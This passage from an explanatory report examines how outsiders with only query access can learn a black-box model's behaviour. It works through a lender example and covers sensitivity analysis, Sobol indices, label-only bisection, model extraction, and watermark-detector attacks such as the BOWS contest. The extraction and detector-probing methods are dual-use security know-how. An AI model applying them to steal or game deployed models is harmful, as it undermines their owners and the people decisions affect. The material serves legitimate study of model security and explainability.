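# How outsiders can learn a black-box model's behaviour, and when they know it better than its owner

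## What does it mean for an outsider to know a model better than its owner?

Lenders, insurers and many other organisations leave part of their decisions to machine-learning models. These are formulas that turn facts about a new case into a score or a decision, using parameters that a computer has fitted to past cases. Most people who deal with such a model never see its parameters, its code or the data behind it. They send in something, such as a loan application, and get something back, so the model is a black box to them. They can still learn a lot about it by sending inputs and comparing the outputs, and statisticians and security researchers have developed various methods for doing this. In 2019 these methods led to the stronger claim that a patient outsider may come to understand a model better than the organisation that runs it.

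In *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* (O'Reilly, 20 March 2019), Patrick Hall, a data scientist at the software company H2O.ai, told people who build predictive models that a motivated attacker "can, over time, learn more about your overly complex blackbox modeling system" than its own team knows. The attacker could use model-agnostic explanation methods, which describe a model's behaviour from its inputs and outputs alone, and "old-school sensitivity analysis", which measures how much the output changes when the inputs change.

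Hall gave two causes, complexity and staff turnover. By complexity he meant the models themselves, the elaborate ways of deriving input columns from raw data, and the long lists of software packages that the system depends on. He attributed the turnover to what he called an overheated job market for data scientists. Complexity makes knowledge of a model hard to acquire, but an organisation could lose much of that knowledge through turnover even if its model is fairly simple.

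He described the O'Reilly essay as brainstorming and said that he was no security expert. He considered only linear models (weighted sums of the inputs) and tree-based models (series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs), which a team trains once on a fixed set of data. His claim about the attacker's superior knowledge is a practitioner's judgement. It is a reasonable starting point, but he offered no experiment or case to support it.

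The later versions are softer. *Can Your Machine Learning Model Be Hacked?!* (2019), the synopsis that H2O.ai published that May, says only that it is "possible" for a malicious actor to learn more than the owner knows. By September, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues were writing that an attacker "may be able to" learn more than the model's original creators. The change from owner to creators matters more than the hedging. Staff turnover strongly supports the claim that an attacker could know more than the current owner, since the people who understood the model may have left. It doesn't support the claim that he could know more than the creators, which has to rest on complexity alone.

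### A lender's score

A small example makes the terms easier to pin down. Suppose a lender describes each applicant by three numbers, x1, x2 and x3, each of which runs from −1 to 1. Across applicants the three are independent, and every value in the range is equally likely. The model computes the score

f = x1 + x2·x3

and the lender approves the loan when f is above 0. The lender's staff, however, have written in the model's documentation that only x1 matters. It is an easy mistake to make, because x2 and x3 have an effect only through their product.

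An applicant with x1 = −0.2, x2 = 0.9 and x3 = 0.8 has a score of −0.2 + 0.72 = 0.52 and gets the loan, although anyone who relied on the documentation would expect a refusal. If x3 were −0.8 instead, the score would fall to −0.92 and the applicant would be refused, even though x1 had not changed.

An outsider is a person who has query access to this model and nothing else. An attacker is an outsider with a hostile aim. The owner is the organisation that builds or runs the model and answers for it, here the lender. A query is one input together with the output that comes back, which may be a label (approve or refuse) or a score (0.52). A score reveals much more than a label. Suppose the outsider sets x1 to 0 and leaves x2 = 0.9 and x3 = 0.8. A service that returns scores gives 0.72, which is the entire contribution of x2 and x3 for this applicant. A service that returns labels gives "approve",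 which fits any positive score. The outsider can still recover the number by searching for the value of x1 at which the decision flips, halving the interval with each query. Once the outsider knows that x1 = −1 brings refusal and x1 = 1 brings approval, eight more queries narrow the location of the flip, at x1 = −0.72, to an interval less than 0.01 wide.

The query budget is the number of queries the outsider can make. Price, rate limits and patience all set it.

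A surrogate is a second model that someone trains on the first model's answers. *Can Your Machine Learning Model Be Hacked?!* calls it "a model of another model". Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which would compare the lender's decisions with what borrowers later did, so a surrogate can have high fidelity and still copy every mistake. Model extraction means using queries to build a high-fidelity surrogate or to recover the first model's parameters.

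The documentation can also serve as a crude surrogate that approves whenever x1 is above 0. This rule fails when x2·x3 has the opposite sign to x1 and is larger in size. The size of x1 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that x2·x3 exceeds it in size equals the average size of x2·x3, which is ½ × ½ = ¼. The signs are opposite half the time, so the rule fails on one applicant in eight, and its fidelity is 87.5%. An outsider who trained a surrogate with 95% fidelity would predict decisions 7.5 percentage points more accurately than the lender's own documentation.

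A single fidelity figure can mislead because it depends on which inputs are sampled. The documentation's rule agrees with the model 97.6% of the time among applicants whose x1 is above 0.5 in absolute value, but only 77.4% of the time among the others. A lender who dealt mostly with clear-cut applicants could have a wrong account of the model for years and see little sign of it. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a structured review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, likewise warns that a surrogate can agree with a decision tree on ordinary test data and still miss whole branches that those data never reach. When researchers claim to have recovered a model's full behaviour, the review recommends that they also check inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space.

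### What the label "black box" leaves out

In this report, a black-box model is one that users can query but whose parameters, code and training data they cannot see. This definition does not specify what a query returns. Oksuz and colleagues object that researchers use "black-box" for services that are not equivalent. Some return only a label, some add a counterfactual (a nearby input that receives a different decision), and some return the full gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each input.

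The lender's model shows how different they are. For the applicant above, the gradient is 1 for x1, 0.8 for x2 and 0.9 for x3. One such answer refutes the documentation, even though the outsider has seen neither the parameters nor the code. One label would also have refuted it here, but only because this applicant happened to be among the one in eight whose label contradicts it. The label would not have shown which of the other inputs was responsible. Calling the gradient service "white-box" would be no better, since the parameters are secret.

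The review's remedy is to separate what the outsider knows about the model from how the outsider gets an explanation of it. Oksuz and colleagues describe each attack by six items, which we can fill in for the lender example.

| Item | What it asks | For the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What is the outsider after? | To predict decisions and say why they come out as they do |
| Knowledge of the model | Does the outsider know its parameters, its type or its training data? | No |
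| Prediction output | Does a query return a label or a score? | Either, and the answer changes the cost |
| Explanation | Does the outsider get one, and by what route? | From the lender, or by calculation |
| Other data and knowledge | What does the outsider bring along? | The three inputs and their ranges |
| Queries | How many, and can each one depend on earlier answers? | Up to the query budget; yes |

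Even the row on knowledge of the model can leave out an assumption about what the attacker knows. *Cutpurse* (2026) studies extraction from models that work on tables of data. Its attacker receives neither parameters nor training data, as in a full black-box setting, but the experiments train the surrogate in the same family of models as the target, on the assumption that an attacker can identify the type. An outsider who has to guess the type starts with less information.

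The row on explanations, like the rest of the subject, requires distinguishing released explanations from self-computed ones. The service returns a released explanation with its prediction, as when a lender sends a refusal together with the inputs that counted most against the applicant. The outsider calculates a self-computed explanation from predictions alone. Oksuz and colleagues call these routes "target-released" and "attacker-derived", and list three more: an explanation made for another customer that leaks or gets passed on, privileged access during training or debugging, and a general explanation of the whole model that the owner publishes. An outsider with only query access can get only released and self-computed explanations.

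The owner can stop releasing explanations, but outsiders can still compute their own, because doing so requires only the model's predictions. This uses more of the query budget than requesting a released explanation. A released explanation takes one request, but with some methods the server evaluates the model many times to produce it. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they are counting requests or model evaluations, since otherwise an attack with "100 queries" might involve 100 evaluations or a very large number of them.

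The owner could have kept and read any explanation its own system released, though it may not have done so. If an outsider computes an explanation himself, the owner may never have seen it. Hall's claim in the O'Reilly essay concerns this second case, in which an attacker runs publicly available tools.

### Access and knowledge

The owner has far more access to the model than an outsider does, including the parameters, code, training data and logs of past queries, and can run the model as often as it likes. The owner can also send any query an outsider can, usually faster and for less money.

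A person knows a model's behaviour to the extent that, before running the model, they can predict its output on a new input and explain that output with reasons that still hold when the input changes. The knowledge gap is the difference between the outsider and the owner in this ability. The definition excludes finding the output by running the model, because the owner can always do that. If it counted as knowledge, no outsider could ever know the model better, and the 2019 claim would be false by definition.

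An owner with full access to a model does not necessarily know it better than an outsider. The lender's formula is so short that anyone who opened the file would spot the product of x2 and x3. In a tree-based model of the usual size, the same interaction would be spread across many yes-or-no splits, with no label showing that x2 and x3 work together. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), weaknesses in such models are often harder to identify precisely than those in ordinary software, because the models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, though the weaknesses can be easy to exploit. The owner of ordinary software can ask the programmer what a line is for, but with a trained model there may be nobody who decided that x2 should matter.

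An outsider's lead is therefore never inevitable, because the owner could have sent the same queries and drawn the same conclusions. An outsider gets ahead when the owner, despite its advantages, has not run those queries, or has run them but lost the answer when the person who knew it left. So whether an outsider knows a model better than its owner depends at least as much on how organisations behave as on mathematics.

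An outsider whose surrogate is itself a large, opaque model might predict the lender's decisions almost perfectly and have no idea why they come out as they do. An outsider's knowledge can also be limited to certain inputs. Marro and Lombardi (2023) point out in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that an attacker can concentrate on one input at a time, while a defender has to secure a large part of the input space. Similarly, an applicant who has studied only cases close to her own may know how the model treats them better than anyone at the lender, and know nothing about the rest. Whether she knows the model "better" depends on the range of inputs being compared, so any such claim should specify that range.

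### Three premises

Hall's sentence bundles together three premises, and each could be false while the other two are true:

1. An outsider can learn a model's behaviour from queries.
2. Owners often do not know that behaviour themselves.
3. An outsider can exploit the difference.

Whether queries suffice is the easiest of these questions to study, because researchers can measure fidelity against the number of queries. There was evidence before 2019 that queries can suffice. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues cite public demonstrations of model extraction against BigML and Amazon Machine Learning, two services that sold predictions online. But copying a model is not the same as understanding it, and success on one type of model is weak evidence of how many queries another type would need. If the queries an outsider can make to the lender's model yield a surrogate with less than 87.5% fidelity,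 the outsider has learned less than the documentation already contained, even though the documentation is wrong.

The premise about owners is much harder to check, since organisations do not publish what their staff fail to understand. O'Reilly's *Security for Machine Learning*, a chapter in a handbook on high-risk uses of machine learning, gives some reason to believe it. According to the chapter, textbook assessment of a model will not detect the known security weaknesses. Such assessment largely means checking how often the model is right on cases held back from training. The lender's model could do very well on that check while everyone at the lender believed that only x1 mattered. This shows how an owner could remain ignorant. To justify the word "often" in the premise, we would also need to know how many owners rely on textbook assessment alone, and the chapter's claim does not tell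 us that.

An attacker can exploit a model without knowing it better than its owner does, though a successful attack is easily mistaken for proof of superior knowledge. An attacker may find something profitable by trial and error, such as the combination of clicks in *Can Your Machine Learning Model Be Hacked?!* that makes a shop's website offer a large promotion, and understand nothing else about the model. Attackers may also have the easier task for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Marro and Lombardi prove this for classifiers built as ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network. The attacker must decide whether some small change to an input will flip the classification. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that is fast in every case. The defender must find parameters that rule out every such change, and even for a single input this belongs to a class of problems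 that computer scientists believe to be harder still. The proof concerns worst cases, so it does not settle how hard either task is for a particular lender's model, but the asymmetry would hold even if the defender knew everything about the network.

Marro and Lombardi also mention an informational advantage, in that an attacker can study the target through genuine queries while the defender has no similar way to study the attacker. They add that nobody has yet analysed this advantage formally. It differs from the one Hall had in mind because it concerns what the defender knows about the attacker, not about its own model.

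A case supports the 2019 claim only if the outsider used something about the model that the owner did not know. The applicant with x1 = −0.2 would be such a case if she had discovered the product of x2 and x3 and adjusted x2 to get her loan while the lender's staff watched x1. She would also have to be able to change x2. If x2 were her age, she could know the model better than anyone at the lender and still be unable to profit from it.

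## What can an outsider learn by changing inputs and watching the output?

The applicant in the lender example could benefit from the product of x2 and x3 only if she discovered it, and she can discover it only by querying the model. Sensitivity analysis offers several ways to do this. For a model with 30 inputs, the method below that needs the most queries uses about a thousand times as many as the one that needs the fewest, but the methods that use few queries can miss the product completely. We assume for now that the lender's service returns scores.

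### Changing one input at a time

The obvious way to start is to pick a baseline applicant, change one input, note how far the score moves, put the input back and go on to the next. Trying k new values for each of d inputs takes kd + 1 queries, including one for the baseline, so five new values for each of 30 inputs would take 151.

The outsider's findings depend heavily on the baseline. The worst choice here is the average applicant, with all three inputs at 0, although it seems a natural one. From that baseline, raising x1 to 0.5 raises the score from 0 to 0.5. Moving x2 anywhere between −1 and 1 leaves the score at 0, because the model multiplies x2 by x3, which is 0. Moving x3 alone has no effect for the same reason. An outsider who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the lender's mistaken documentation was correct. The lender's staff could easily have made the mistake in the same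 way.

Almost any other baseline exposes the mistake. For the applicant with x1 = −0.2, x2 = 0.9 and x3 = 0.8, reducing x2 to 0.4 lowers the score from 0.52 to 0.12. So two queries are enough to refute the claim that x2 has no effect. They don't show how much x2 matters across applicants, or that its effect depends on x3.

An outsider can compute a gradient in much the same way, with small steps. The slope for x2 is approximately

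(f(x1, x2 + h, x3) − f(x1, x2, x3)) / h

where h is the size of the step. One query for the starting point and one for each input make d + 1 queries, or 31 for a model with 30 inputs. With h = 0.1, the same applicant's score rises from 0.52 to 0.60 when x2 goes from 0.9 to 1, which gives a slope of 0.8. Four queries thus yield the whole gradient (1, 0.8, 0.9), even if the lender never releases one. For the average applicant the gradient is (1, 0, 0), so the blind spot remains.

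The step should not be too small. If the service rounds scores to two decimals, a step of 0.001 in x2 changes this applicant's score by 0.0008, which rounding will usually hide. The problem is worse with tree-based models, because their score stays constant between splits. A tiny step will nearly always give a slope of zero, even for an important input, so the outsider needs steps large enough to cross a split.

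### Starting from many applicants

An outsider can address the problem of relying on one baseline by using several. The statistician Max Morris published a method for doing this with few queries in 1991. The outsider picks a random applicant, changes one input and keeps the change, then changes the next input, until every input has moved once. Each query serves as the baseline for the next, so a walk through all d inputs takes d + 1 queries, no more than estimating a gradient. The walk gives one "elementary effect" per input, which is the change in the score divided by the change in the input. Repeating the walk from r random applicants takes r(d + 1) queries, so ten walks through 30 inputs take 310.

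One walk through the lender's model starts at (0.2, −0.5, 0.6), where the score is −0.1. Raising x1 by 0.5 brings the score to 0.4, an effect of 1 per unit. Raising x2 by 0.5 then brings it to 0.7, an effect of 0.6 per unit. Lowering x3 by 0.5 changes nothing, because x2 is now 0. A single walk can mislead, just as a single baseline can, so the outsider needs several walks.

Over many walks, the outsider calculates the average size of each input's effects and their standard deviation. The effect of x1 is always 1, so its standard deviation is 0. The effect of x2 equals the current value of x3, so its average size is about 0.5 and its standard deviation about 0.58. The average ignores signs because the positive and negative effects of x2 would otherwise cancel to 0. The large standard deviation means that the effect of x2 changes with the inputs' values. Either x2 interacts with another input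 or the score is a curved function of x2 alone, and these two statistics can't show which.

### Dividing up the variance

The outsider can use Sobol indices to find out how much of the model's behaviour comes from the product. The outsider draws many applicants at random, measures the variance of their scores, and divides that variance among the inputs and their combinations. When the inputs are independent, any score with a finite variance splits in exactly one way into a constant, a part for each input, a part for each pair, and so on, such that the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the score.

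In the lender's model, the part for x1 is x1 itself, with a variance of 1/3. The part for the pair x2 and x3 is their product, with a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. All the other parts are zero. The total variance is 4/9, so x1 accounts for 0.75 of it and the interaction between x2 and x3 for 0.25.

With 30 inputs there would be 2^30 parts, more than a billion, and the outsider would normally settle for two numbers per input. The first-order index is

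Si = Var(E[f | xi]) / Var(f)

To get it, fix xi at some value, average the score over all the other inputs, and see how much that average changes as xi changes. For x2 the average is 0 at every value, so S2 = 0. The total index is

STi = E[Var(f | all inputs except xi)] / Var(f)

The total index of xi instead measures how much the score varies, on average, when only xi changes. With x3 fixed, varying x2 gives a variance of x3²/3, which averages 1/9 over applicants, so the total index of x2 is 0.25. The total index is also 0.25 for x3, and it is 0.75 for x1. The three add up to 1.25 because the product of x2 and x3 counts towards both of their indices.

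An outsider who doesn't have the formula must estimate these indices from queries. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) uses the following scheme. The outsider draws two lists of N random applicants, A and B. For each input i, the outsider then makes a copy of A that takes its values of input i from B. With d inputs, that makes d + 2 lists and N(d + 2) queries.

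Suppose a row of A is (−0.2, 0.9, 0.8), with a score of 0.52, and the matching row of B has x2 = −0.3. The copy for x2 is then (−0.2, −0.3, 0.8), with a score of −0.44. Only x2 changed, so it must have caused the drop of 0.96. Half the average squared difference in score over all N rows, divided by the variance of the scores, estimates the total index of x2. Comparing the copy with the row of B, which shares only its x2 value, gives the first-order index in a similar way.

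The required N depends on how precise the outsider wants the estimate to be. With plain random sampling, the estimate of x2's total index in the lender's model has a standard error of about 0.09 at N = 32 (160 queries) and about 0.016 at N = 1,000 (5,000 queries). Even the smaller sample would usually be enough to show that the documentation is wrong, and the larger one would show fairly precisely how wrong it is.

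| Method | Queries | d = 3 | d = 30 | Finding for x2 in the lender's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time from the average applicant, 5 new values each | 5d + 1 | 16 | 151 | No effect |
| Gradient at one applicant | d + 1 | 4 | 31 | A slope equal to that applicant's x3 |
| Morris, 10 walks | 10(d + 1) | 40 | 310 | An effect that varies |
| Sobol, N = 1,000 | 1,000(d + 2) | 5,000 | 32,000 | First-order index near 0, total index near 0.25 |

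*Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability* (Duan and Ökten, 2023) describes a method between Morris and Sobol. The outsider computes gradients at many random applicants and averages the squared slope for each input. If every input is uniform between 0 and 1, the total index can't exceed this average divided by the product of π² and the variance of the score. When the lender's inputs are rescaled to that range, x2 has an average squared slope of 4/3, which gives an upper bound of 0.30, close to the true 0.25. An outsider with 30 inputs to test could discard those with an upper bound near zero and use the remaining queries on the rest. The bound requires slopes to exist, so it doesn't cover tree-based models.

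A gap between an input's first-order and total indices shows that the input interacts with something, but not with what. In a model with three inputs where x1 has no interactions, x2 and x3 must interact with each other, but in a model with 30 inputs the indices may not identify the pairs. The outsider can test a suspected pair with four queries: the baseline, each input changed alone, and both changed together. In the lender's model, starting from the average applicant, setting either x2 or x3 to 1 adds nothing to the output, while setting both to 1 adds 1. Testing all 435 pairs among 30 inputs this way would take 466 queries, far fewer than the Sobol analysis, but the results would hold only around that baseline.

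The indices also depend on the range of applicants the outsider samples. If x2 and x3 ran only from −0.5 to 0.5, the interaction would account for 2% of the variance instead of 25%, even though the formula would be the same. An outsider who guesses the ranges badly can therefore get indices that are correct for the sampled applicants but wrong for the real ones.

### From three inputs to an image

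Images have too many inputs for these counts to be practical. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, so even N = 32 would require 1.6 million queries. Fel and colleagues made the analysis workable by dividing the picture into a grid of 11 by 11 regions and treating each region as one input. Each query sends a copy of the picture with some regions faded towards a plain shade, each to a different degree. They spread the degrees of fading evenly over the possible combinations, because random draws leave gaps. With 121 regions and N = 32, the method needs 32 × 123 = 3,936 queries, about half the 8,000 used by RISE, the leading black-box method.

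The result is a heat map of how much each region influenced the classifier's score for one picture. Fel and colleagues judged these maps in two ways, one of which was to check whether the hottest point lay inside the box that people had drawn around the object. On two standard photo collections and two networks, the hottest point fell inside the box 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points more often with their basic method than with RISE. The gain is modest, and the test measures agreement with people, who may not look at what the network uses.

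The other was to delete the pixels that a map ranked highest and measure how quickly the score fell. This is closer to what an outsider needs to know. Lower numbers are better:

| Method | Needs internal access? | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol total index | No | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| RISE | No | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Occlusion (one region at a time) | No | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
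| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Pixels in random order | No | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

According to the abstract, the method surpasses even the best methods with internal access. On this test it did so for only one of four networks, and narrowly. But an outsider with only scores came close to what the owner could get with internal access, which matters more here than which method did best.

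Changing one region at a time did worse than deleting pixels at random. On film reviews, however, removing one word at a time gave the best ranking of any method Fel and colleagues tried, on both text classifiers. The Sobol masks removed half the words on average, so they often removed the few words that conveyed the verdict. When the researchers changed the masks to remove far fewer words, the Sobol method caught up on the one network for which they give a figure. The outsider has to choose changes that suit the data, because a method that needs more computation isn't automatically better.

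Reducing the query count further, to 492, gave a deletion score of 0.151 on ResNet50V2, which is worse than 0.121 but much better than random order. These figures are for a single picture, so explaining a thousand pictures at the full budget would take almost four million queries.

It is also unclear how much people learn from such maps. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Thomas Fel reported that these heat maps did little to help real users understand a model in complex cases, though they were good enough to reveal biases in simple ones. An outsider may thus rank the regions of a picture accurately and still be unable to predict what the classifier will do with the next one.

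### When the service returns only labels

Now suppose the lender's service returns only "approve" or "refuse". Most changes then have no visible effect. Lowering x2 from 0.9 to 0.4 cuts our applicant's score by 0.40, but she still gets the loan.

The outsider could write 1 for approve and 0 for refuse and run the Sobol analysis on those numbers. The resulting indices would correctly describe the decision, but not the score behind it. For the lender's model, x1 would have a first-order index of 0.63 instead of 0.75, and x2 and x3 would have total indices of 0.33 instead of 0.25. The interactions look stronger because the cut-off adds new ones. For example, when x1 is close to 1, x2 can hardly affect the decision, however much it moves the score.

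Bisection, the halving search that found this applicant's flip at x1 = −0.72, can also locate the boundary between approval and refusal on the line from any approved input to any refused one. If the outsider repeats the search along x1 with x2 lowered to 0.4, the flip comes at −0.32. Lowering x2 by 0.5 has moved the flip by 0.40, and the ratio of 0.8 is the slope of the score that the service withheld.

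An outsider can therefore use the value of x1 at which the decision flips in place of the score. Finding each value takes about ten queries, including two to check the ends of the range, so the methods above need roughly ten times as many queries. This requires an input like x1 that can reverse the decision whatever the other inputs are, and many models won't have one.

If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, an outsider can recover the whole model by bisection, as Quiring, Arp and Rieck describe in *Fraternal Twins* (2017). From one fixed starting point, the outsider changes one input at a time and uses bisection to find where the decision flips. An input with twice the weight needs to move only half as far, so the distances give the weights up to a common factor, which doesn't affect decisions. At ten queries per input, a model with 30 inputs takes about 300 queries, provided that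 every search finds a flip.

### Watermark detectors

Researchers on image watermarks were studying the same problem in the 1990s. Such a watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher adds to a picture to show who owns it, and a detector is a program that checks for the pattern. Anyone can query a detector that is inside a media player or on a public website.

Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, observed that each such query reveals at most one bit of information about the watermark, since the answer is yes or no. The same limit applies to a lender that returns only yes-or-no labels. Finding 30 unknown weights, each to one part in 256, requires 8 bits per weight, so it takes at least 240 queries. Bisection needs about 300, which is close to that minimum.

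The sensitivity attack starts by altering a marked picture until it lies just inside the boundary, where a slight change can flip the answer. The attacker then changes one component of the picture at a time and records which changes flip it. This adapts the finite-difference gradient to labels. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (El Choubassi and Moulin, 2005) gives a version that estimates the watermark in at most n + 1 operations for a signal with n components, matching the d + 1 above. This version relies on the boundary having a simple shape. Even with such a boundary, a 512 by 512 picture could take 262,145 operations if every pixel counts as a component.

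These attackers mostly knew what kind of detector they were facing, but entrants in the Break Our Watermarking System contest (BOWS) did not. The organisers published three watermarked pictures and put a detector online but kept its design secret. Entrants had to make the watermark undetectable while keeping the pictures above a set quality. The contest's first phase ran from 15 December 2005 to 15 March 2006.

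The team that won this phase worked out the detector's design first. In *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (2007), Craver, Atakli and Yu explain that they submitted pictures so badly damaged that only one kind of detector could still find the mark. When one unrecognisable picture came back as marked, they concluded that the detector split pictures into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and analysed the frequencies in each block. They then erased groups of frequencies to see which ones the detector didn't need, and narrowed the mark down to 12 frequencies per block, which matched the design that the organisers later revealed. They also found that the detector was oversensitive to isolated spikes of noise. Much of this came from changes that didn't affect the result, because a detector that still finds the mark after most of the picture has gone must be using what is left.

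According to Craver and colleagues, this kind of human-guided work took only dozens of queries, partly because they knew how people usually build watermarks. They also tried to automate the process on their own test detector, which reported a watermark when a picture's correlation with it exceeded 0.5. Their program repeatedly added random noise to a picture, keeping each addition only if the detector still reported a watermark, until the picture was mostly noise and lay near the boundary. The program did this twice because, in a space with many dimensions, two such pictures have almost nothing in common except the watermark, so the correlation between them is close to the square of the threshold. It needed 1,016 queries on average to estimate just the threshold. The two tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a good guess can replace many queries, as it did in the four-query test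 for a suspected pair.

Another contestant, Andreas Westfeld, first tried removing single frequencies. As he recounts in *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (2006), this never removed the mark, so he tried pairs, triples and quadruples, and also ended up with 12 frequencies. Changes that do nothing on their own can matter together, which is the same difficulty an outsider faces when starting from the average applicant.

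He then ran a sensitivity attack, after the first phase had closed and the organisers had disclosed the algorithm. The first attempt gave contradictory results. He moved 4,096 components up and down, and 308 of them made the mark disappear in both directions, probably because the detector's boundary was partly random. A refined version worked, but it needed about 100,000 queries per picture. For this sort of attack, the owner's rate limit matters as much as technique, because it determines how long the attack takes. At the contest's original limit of 40 queries a day from one internet address, one picture would have taken almost seven years. By the time he ran the attack, the limit was 3,000 a day, which reduces the time to about five weeks.

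BOWS is good evidence that queries alone can reveal how an unknown system works. It's weaker evidence that outsiders can know more than the owner, because the organisers used a published algorithm and already knew about the blocks and frequencies. The sensitivity to noise spikes is the only finding that might have been new to them.

Quiring and colleagues argue that researchers in watermarking and machine learning developed the same attacks separately, without noticing the overlap. A watermark detector is a two-class classifier, and in both fields the attacker looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the boundary between classes. They note that one of El Choubassi and Moulin's methods is very similar to one that Lowd and Meek devised for classifiers. The two fields differed in emphasis, however. Watermark researchers generally assumed that the attacker would see only a yes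 or no, and they had already built detectors that check for queries clustering near the boundary, a defence that Quiring and colleagues had not found in machine learning.

The two cases are more alike in strategy than in the number of operations needed. El Choubassi and Moulin needed only n + 1 because their detectors had boundaries of a simple, known shape. A lender's model made of hundreds of decision trees has a boundary with many corners, so an outsider who bisects towards it locates only one small piece of it.

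## What do explanation methods add when the outsider computes them?

The outsider can infer from a total index of 0.25 for x2 that the input matters, but not whether a higher x2 would help or hurt a given applicant, or what would turn her refusal into an approval. Model-agnostic explanation methods address such questions, but explaining one decision may take thousands of queries.

### Curves for one input

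A partial dependence curve shows how the average score changes with one input, such as x2. The outsider takes a set of applicants, gives them all the same value of x2, keeps their other inputs unchanged, and averages the model's scores. Repeating this for a range of x2 values gives the curve. With 20 values and 100 applicants, one curve takes 2,000 queries, and a full set for 30 inputs takes 60,000.

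In the lender's model, setting x2 to v gives an applicant the score x1 + v·x3. Both x1 and x3 average 0, so the average score is 0 for every v, and the curve is flat. The first-order index of x2 was also 0 because, when the inputs are independent, that index measures the variance of this curve.

To draw individual conditional expectation curves, the outsider takes the same 2,000 answers and plots one line per applicant instead of averaging them. The slope of each line is that applicant's x3. Someone with x3 = 0.8 gains 1.6 as x2 goes from −1 to 1, and someone with x3 = −0.8 loses as much. About half the lines rise and half fall, which the average had hidden. The lines also help the outsider find which other input x2 interacts with, a question the Sobol indices left open for a model with 30 inputs. The outsider can sort the lines by slope and look for an input that puts the applicants in the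 same order, as x3 does here.

Both kinds of curve can require queries about people who don't exist. Suppose x2 and x3 were always equal among real applicants, perhaps because they measure nearly the same thing. Setting x2 to −1 for someone whose x3 is 0.9 would create an impossible applicant, and the partial dependence curve would average the model's outputs for many such applicants.

Accumulated local effects avoid most of this by moving each applicant only a little. The outsider cuts the range of x2 into intervals and queries each applicant twice, with x2 at the lower and upper edges of the interval containing her own value. He averages the differences within each interval, then adds up the averages from left to right. This takes two queries per applicant however many intervals there are, so for 100 applicants it takes 200 queries per input, a tenth as many as partial dependence.

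If x2 and x3 were always equal, the effect of x2 near any value v would be v itself, and the accumulated curve would be v²/2 plus a constant, which is U-shaped. Partial dependence would still give a flat line. But the lender's inputs are independent, so x3 averages out within each interval and the accumulated curve is flat too. The method addresses the problem of impossible applicants, but it can still hide an interaction because it averages.

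### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one decision at a time. The outsider generates random cases, queries the model on each, gives more weight to those that resemble the applicant, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the model's scores. The fitted weights are a feature attribution for the decision about her. According to its documentation, the LIME library uses 5,000 cases by default for tables of data and 1,000 for images, where the inputs are patches of the picture that LIME switches on or off. Explaining the decisions about 100 applicants at the default for tables would therefore take 500,000 queries.

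The library also needs a description of typical cases, either the training data or summary statistics such as means and standard deviations. An outsider has no training data, but some services have supplied the statistics. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that BigML gave users the range, mean and standard deviation of every feature.

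Take again the applicant with x1 = −0.2, x2 = 0.9 and x3 = 0.8. If the random cases are centred on her, the fitted slopes come out near 1, 0.8 and 0.9, which is the gradient that the outsider could already get with four queries. By default, though, the library centres the cases on the average applicant and relies on the weighting to favour the nearby ones. The width of that weighting is 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, or about 1.3 standard deviations for the lender's three. If the weights follow a bell curve of this width, x2 gets a slope of about 0.30 instead of 0.8, because most of the weight falls on cases closer to the average applicant, for whom x2 does nothing. (This leaves out a further default step, which sorts each numerical input into quartiles.)

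So for a smooth model like the lender's, LIME needs far more queries than a gradient and may describe the applicant less exactly. LIME is more useful for tree-based models because its cases are spread widely enough to cross many splits, which small steps usually don't do.

### Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among her inputs. Lloyd Shapley's formula comes from game theory, where it divides a team's reward among its members. Let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in the set S keep the applicant's values and the others take values from a background sample of other applicants. The value of input i, in a model with d inputs, is

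φi = (1/d) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The result is the change in the average score when input i is added to a set of other inputs, averaged first over all sets of the same size and then over the sizes.

For an applicant at (0.5, 1, 1), the sets give these averages:

| Inputs that keep the applicant's values | Average score |
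|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| x1 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x3 | 0.5 |
| x2 and x3 | 1 |
| All three | 1.5 |

Adding x2 to the empty set changes nothing. Adding it to x1 alone also changes nothing, but adding it to x3 alone adds 1, so the average for sets of size one is 0.5. Adding it to x1 and x3 together adds 1. The value of x2 is therefore (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. By symmetry x3 also gets 0.5, and x1 gets 0.5 because it adds 0.5 to every set.

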